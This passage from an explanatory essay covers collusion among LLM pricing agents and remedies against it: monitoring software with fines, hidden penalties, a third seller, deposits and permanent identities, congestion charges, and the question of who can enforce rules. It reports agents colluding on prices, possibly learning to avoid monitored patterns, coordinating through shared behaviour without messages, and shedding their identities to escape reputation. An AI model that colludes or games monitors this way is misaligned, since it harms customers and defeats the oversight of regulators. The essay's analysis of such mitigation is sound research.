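where $p$ is the chance of a penalty, $S$ is its cost and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion is worth 300 and the monitor punishes it one time in four, the penalty must cost at least 1,200. In practice the firms seldom obeyed from the start. The software penalised or warned firms in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total, or nearly five per run.

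The enforced rules may look better than they are because the software monitored specialisation and concentration, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used to measure success. Firms could have learned to avoid those patterns while limiting competition in another way. The 16% fall in total profits might have helped rule this out, but the fines may have caused part of it. The enforced version also gave firms regular feedback on their conduct, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the feedback.

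Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, comes closer to separating them. Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three interventions: a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market, a hidden penalty for sustained high prices, and a third seller that set prices at random around the old competitive level. The hidden penalty simply lowered the profits the agents saw, and nobody told them why. Garra's collusion index is

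$$\Delta = \frac{\bar p - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average price, $p^N$ the competitive price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. It is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. These results are for the prompt that had led to higher prices:

| Intervention | Average price | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
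| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The penalty brought prices close to the competitive level, although the agents showed no clear sign of knowing about it. This suggests that changing agents' payoffs can work without persuading them. But with one model and seven runs per row, the difference in effect between the warning and the penalty is uncertain. Garra's penalty also relied on knowing the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real regulator would have to estimate from incomplete data on costs and demand.

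Adding a third seller had the largest effect, even though that seller didn't try to undercut the others. Part of the effect is ordinary competition, since the competitive price falls when another seller enters. The index in the last row accounts for this by using a lower benchmark. Although a regulator can't simply create new firms, it can remove barriers to entry.

### Reputation, identity and congestion charges

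Fines require someone with the power to collect them. People often rely on reputation instead, but Anthropic points out that this doesn't yet work for agents, because they have no past record at stake, can't take a dispute to court, and deal with others that won't remember them. Operators can also copy an agent or give it a different job at will.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic model, finds that reputation gives weak protection when an agent can cheaply abandon its identity. Suppose a seller with a good record earns 5 more per job than a newcomer, and a newcomer needs ten jobs to build such a record. Starting again under a new name then costs the seller 50 in lost earnings. If cheating a customer brings in 80, the seller gains 30 by cheating and then changing its name. If it also lost a deposit of 40 when caught, it would lose 10 overall, provided that cheating is always caught.

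A permanent identity would make reputation matter more, because the seller would lose 5 on every future job instead of only the next ten. Digital signatures, like those some OpenAI agents used in July, don't by themselves make an identity permanent, because the sender can make another key. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. Researchers have begun to design reputation penalties for LLM agents in marketplaces, as in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), but the argument for deposits and permanent identities still rests mainly on theory.

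Congestion charges address the job queue more directly. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that platforms should charge agents for the delays they cause others. At a hundredth of a cent per request, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's experiment would have cost $240, or about $2 for each accepted job. An agent that made ten requests would have paid a tenth of a cent. The charge would work only if agents had a limited budget or a reason to save money.

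Even then, similar agents might all respond to the price the same way. If the charge fell at midnight, they could all wait and flood the queue then. Selling a fixed number of slots, or allocating them at random, would avoid this. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* makes a proposal but doesn't test it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market with congestion pricing and ratings, but it focuses on whether business becomes concentrated among a few carriers. A simple test would be to rerun Anthropic's job queue with and without a fee.

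### Who can enforce the rules

All of these remedies need someone who can apply them. Reid and colleagues' three tiers of deployment differ in how much governance the agents are guaranteed to share.

| Tier | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's internal system for processing claims | The insurer can change or stop any agent |
| Federated governance | A marketplace where several firms' agents trade under agreed rules | Each firm controls its own agents, and common rules cover the rest |
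| Open environments | Agents that meet on the public internet | Each organisation can protect its own agents, but wider controls need public infrastructure and collective action |

In the first tier, the insurer could require random branch names, limit requests and choose models whose errors differ. In the second, the marketplace could check identities, hold deposits and fine sellers, as the software in *Institutional AI* did. But the firms that profit from high prices may also influence the rules. In the third, an agent banned from one site may be able to move to another or return under a new name.

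An orchestrator is useful mainly in the first tier, where it could assign branch names or slots in a queue. Firms in a shared market can each have their own orchestrator, but it would direct the firm's agents towards that firm's goals. If a single orchestrator set every seller's price to maximise their combined profit, it would be running a cartel. A market needs something more like a referee, which can penalise sellers without setting their prices. In open environments, nobody can make every agent answer to an orchestrator or a referee.

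Reid and colleagues conclude that organisations should recognise the limits of their control and consider whether to deploy agents beyond them. A company can still limit what its agents may spend or disclose, even if it cannot influence the agents they meet.

### From two sellers to a real market

These institutions are almost untested at scale. Both penalty experiments had only two LLM sellers, while real markets can have thousands, with firms joining, leaving and making private agreements. Small experiments may not even show which way results will change as markets grow. In Keppo and colleagues' study, adding a third seller raised prices, but adding a fifth nearly ended collusion.

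Enforcement could also go wrong in new ways when agents are alike. The software in *Institutional AI* treated it as a possible sign of collusion when firms changed their output in the same direction at the same time. Agents running on the same model might do this only because they react to the same news in the same way. A strict monitor could fine them for being similar, while a lenient one could miss agents that use their similarity to coordinate without exchanging messages.

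This uncertainty is a good reason to introduce rules on a small scale first, but little reason to go without them. Agents already enter markets whose institutions were designed for people, and nobody has tested those institutions at scale on LLM agents either. Fines and deposits do not depend on agents being honest, though agents that can try thousands of strategies may find loopholes faster than people do.

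A marketplace could first apply penalties in some product categories and leave similar ones unchanged. It could also pay testers to run agents that look for profitable ways around the rules. To avoid the main weakness of *Institutional AI*, it should judge success by something the monitor doesn't use, such as the prices customers pay. It would also need enough sellers and different models to show whether the rules still work in markets with more than two firms. A platform can run such a trial because it can suspend sellers and reverse the rules, which nobody can do on the open internet.
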